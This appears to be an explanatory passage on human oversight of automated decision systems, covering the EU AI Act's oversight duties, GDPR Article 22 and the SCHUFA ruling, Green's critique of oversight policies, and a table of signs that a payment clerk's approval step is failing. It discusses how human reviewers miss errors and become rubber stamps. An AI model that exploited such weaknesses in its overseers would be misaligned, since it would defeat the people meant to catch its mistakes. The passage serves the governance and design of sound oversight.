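Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

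Skitka's results give some support to the provision on automation bias, since explaining the bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter, given how little Skitka's crews gained from watching together.

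These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the manufacturer's system is probably not high-risk.

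Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article protects individuals, so it could cover a self-employed supplier but not a limited company.

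A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by calling its system's output advice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose protection at the step that largely determined the result.

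The court did not say how much human review is enough to take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender whose staff approve every recommendation within seconds would struggle to meet that standard. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so companies should check the current text.

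### Green's criticism of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use, and that the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

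In the payment office, for example, a clerk who catches 15% of errors reduces the expected loss by 15%. But if the manager doubles the size of the payments the system handles because the clerk is checking them, the expected loss becomes 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 times what it was with smaller payments and no clerk.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

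One reply is that the rules should be improved rather than abandoned. The World Economic Forum argues that they should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not just be present. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. Both replies concede much of Green's case, and Green, in his own proposal, also asks for evidence that oversight works.

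A stronger reply is that performance depends on the design. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants approved less than half as many forbidden requests with the best display as with the worst, so the claim that people can't supervise these systems is too broad. However, half of the requests were forbidden, and nobody has shown that such results last for years in a workplace where errors are rare.

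Human review also has purposes other than catching errors as they happen. Someone who contests a refused loan points the reviewer to a possible mistake and often brings new evidence, so the reviewer does not have to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions. Green's criticism of constant supervision is therefore a weaker argument against a right to have a person reconsider a decision.

His argument is most persuasive when a system is allowed only because a person reviews its actions, and nobody has tested how well that person catches errors. The manufacturer can guard against this by first calculating the expected loss as if the clerk caught no errors. If that loss is unacceptable, the manufacturer should not let the system make the payments until a test shows that the clerk catches enough errors.

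### When an approval step is failing

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the action is more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is conclusive, because a clerk may be faster because she has become more skilled, and may refuse fewer payments because the system has improved. Planting errors in the payments she reviews can distinguish these explanations from careless review.

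| Sign of a failing approval step | What to do |
|---|---|
| The clerk prevents less loss than her reviews cost, and the company can afford the errors | Remove the approval step, and keep a cap and an undo window |
| She catches fewer planted errors on days with many requests | Narrow it to the payments with the largest expected loss |
| Reviews get shorter and she misses more planted errors | Narrow it, and have her look up the account number herself |
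| Staff approve whole categories in advance to avoid requests | Remove it for harmless actions, and enforce it in software for the others |
| She catches duplicates but not forgeries | Require a phone call for changed accounts, or stop the system from paying them |
| Managers overrule or penalise her refusals | Give the decision to someone who can refuse, or take the action away from the system |
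| The payment sent can differ from the one approved | Take the action away until the software is fixed |

A company should remove a failing approval step only if it can accept the losses without it. The manufacturer may decide to tolerate them on $1,000 payments, but probably not on $10,000 payments to new accounts. If the clerk still catches almost none of the errors in the larger payments after the company has improved the approval requests and sent fewer of them, the company should stop letting the system send those payments. The system can still match the invoice and prepare the paperwork, and the clerk can phone the supplier and enter the payment herself.
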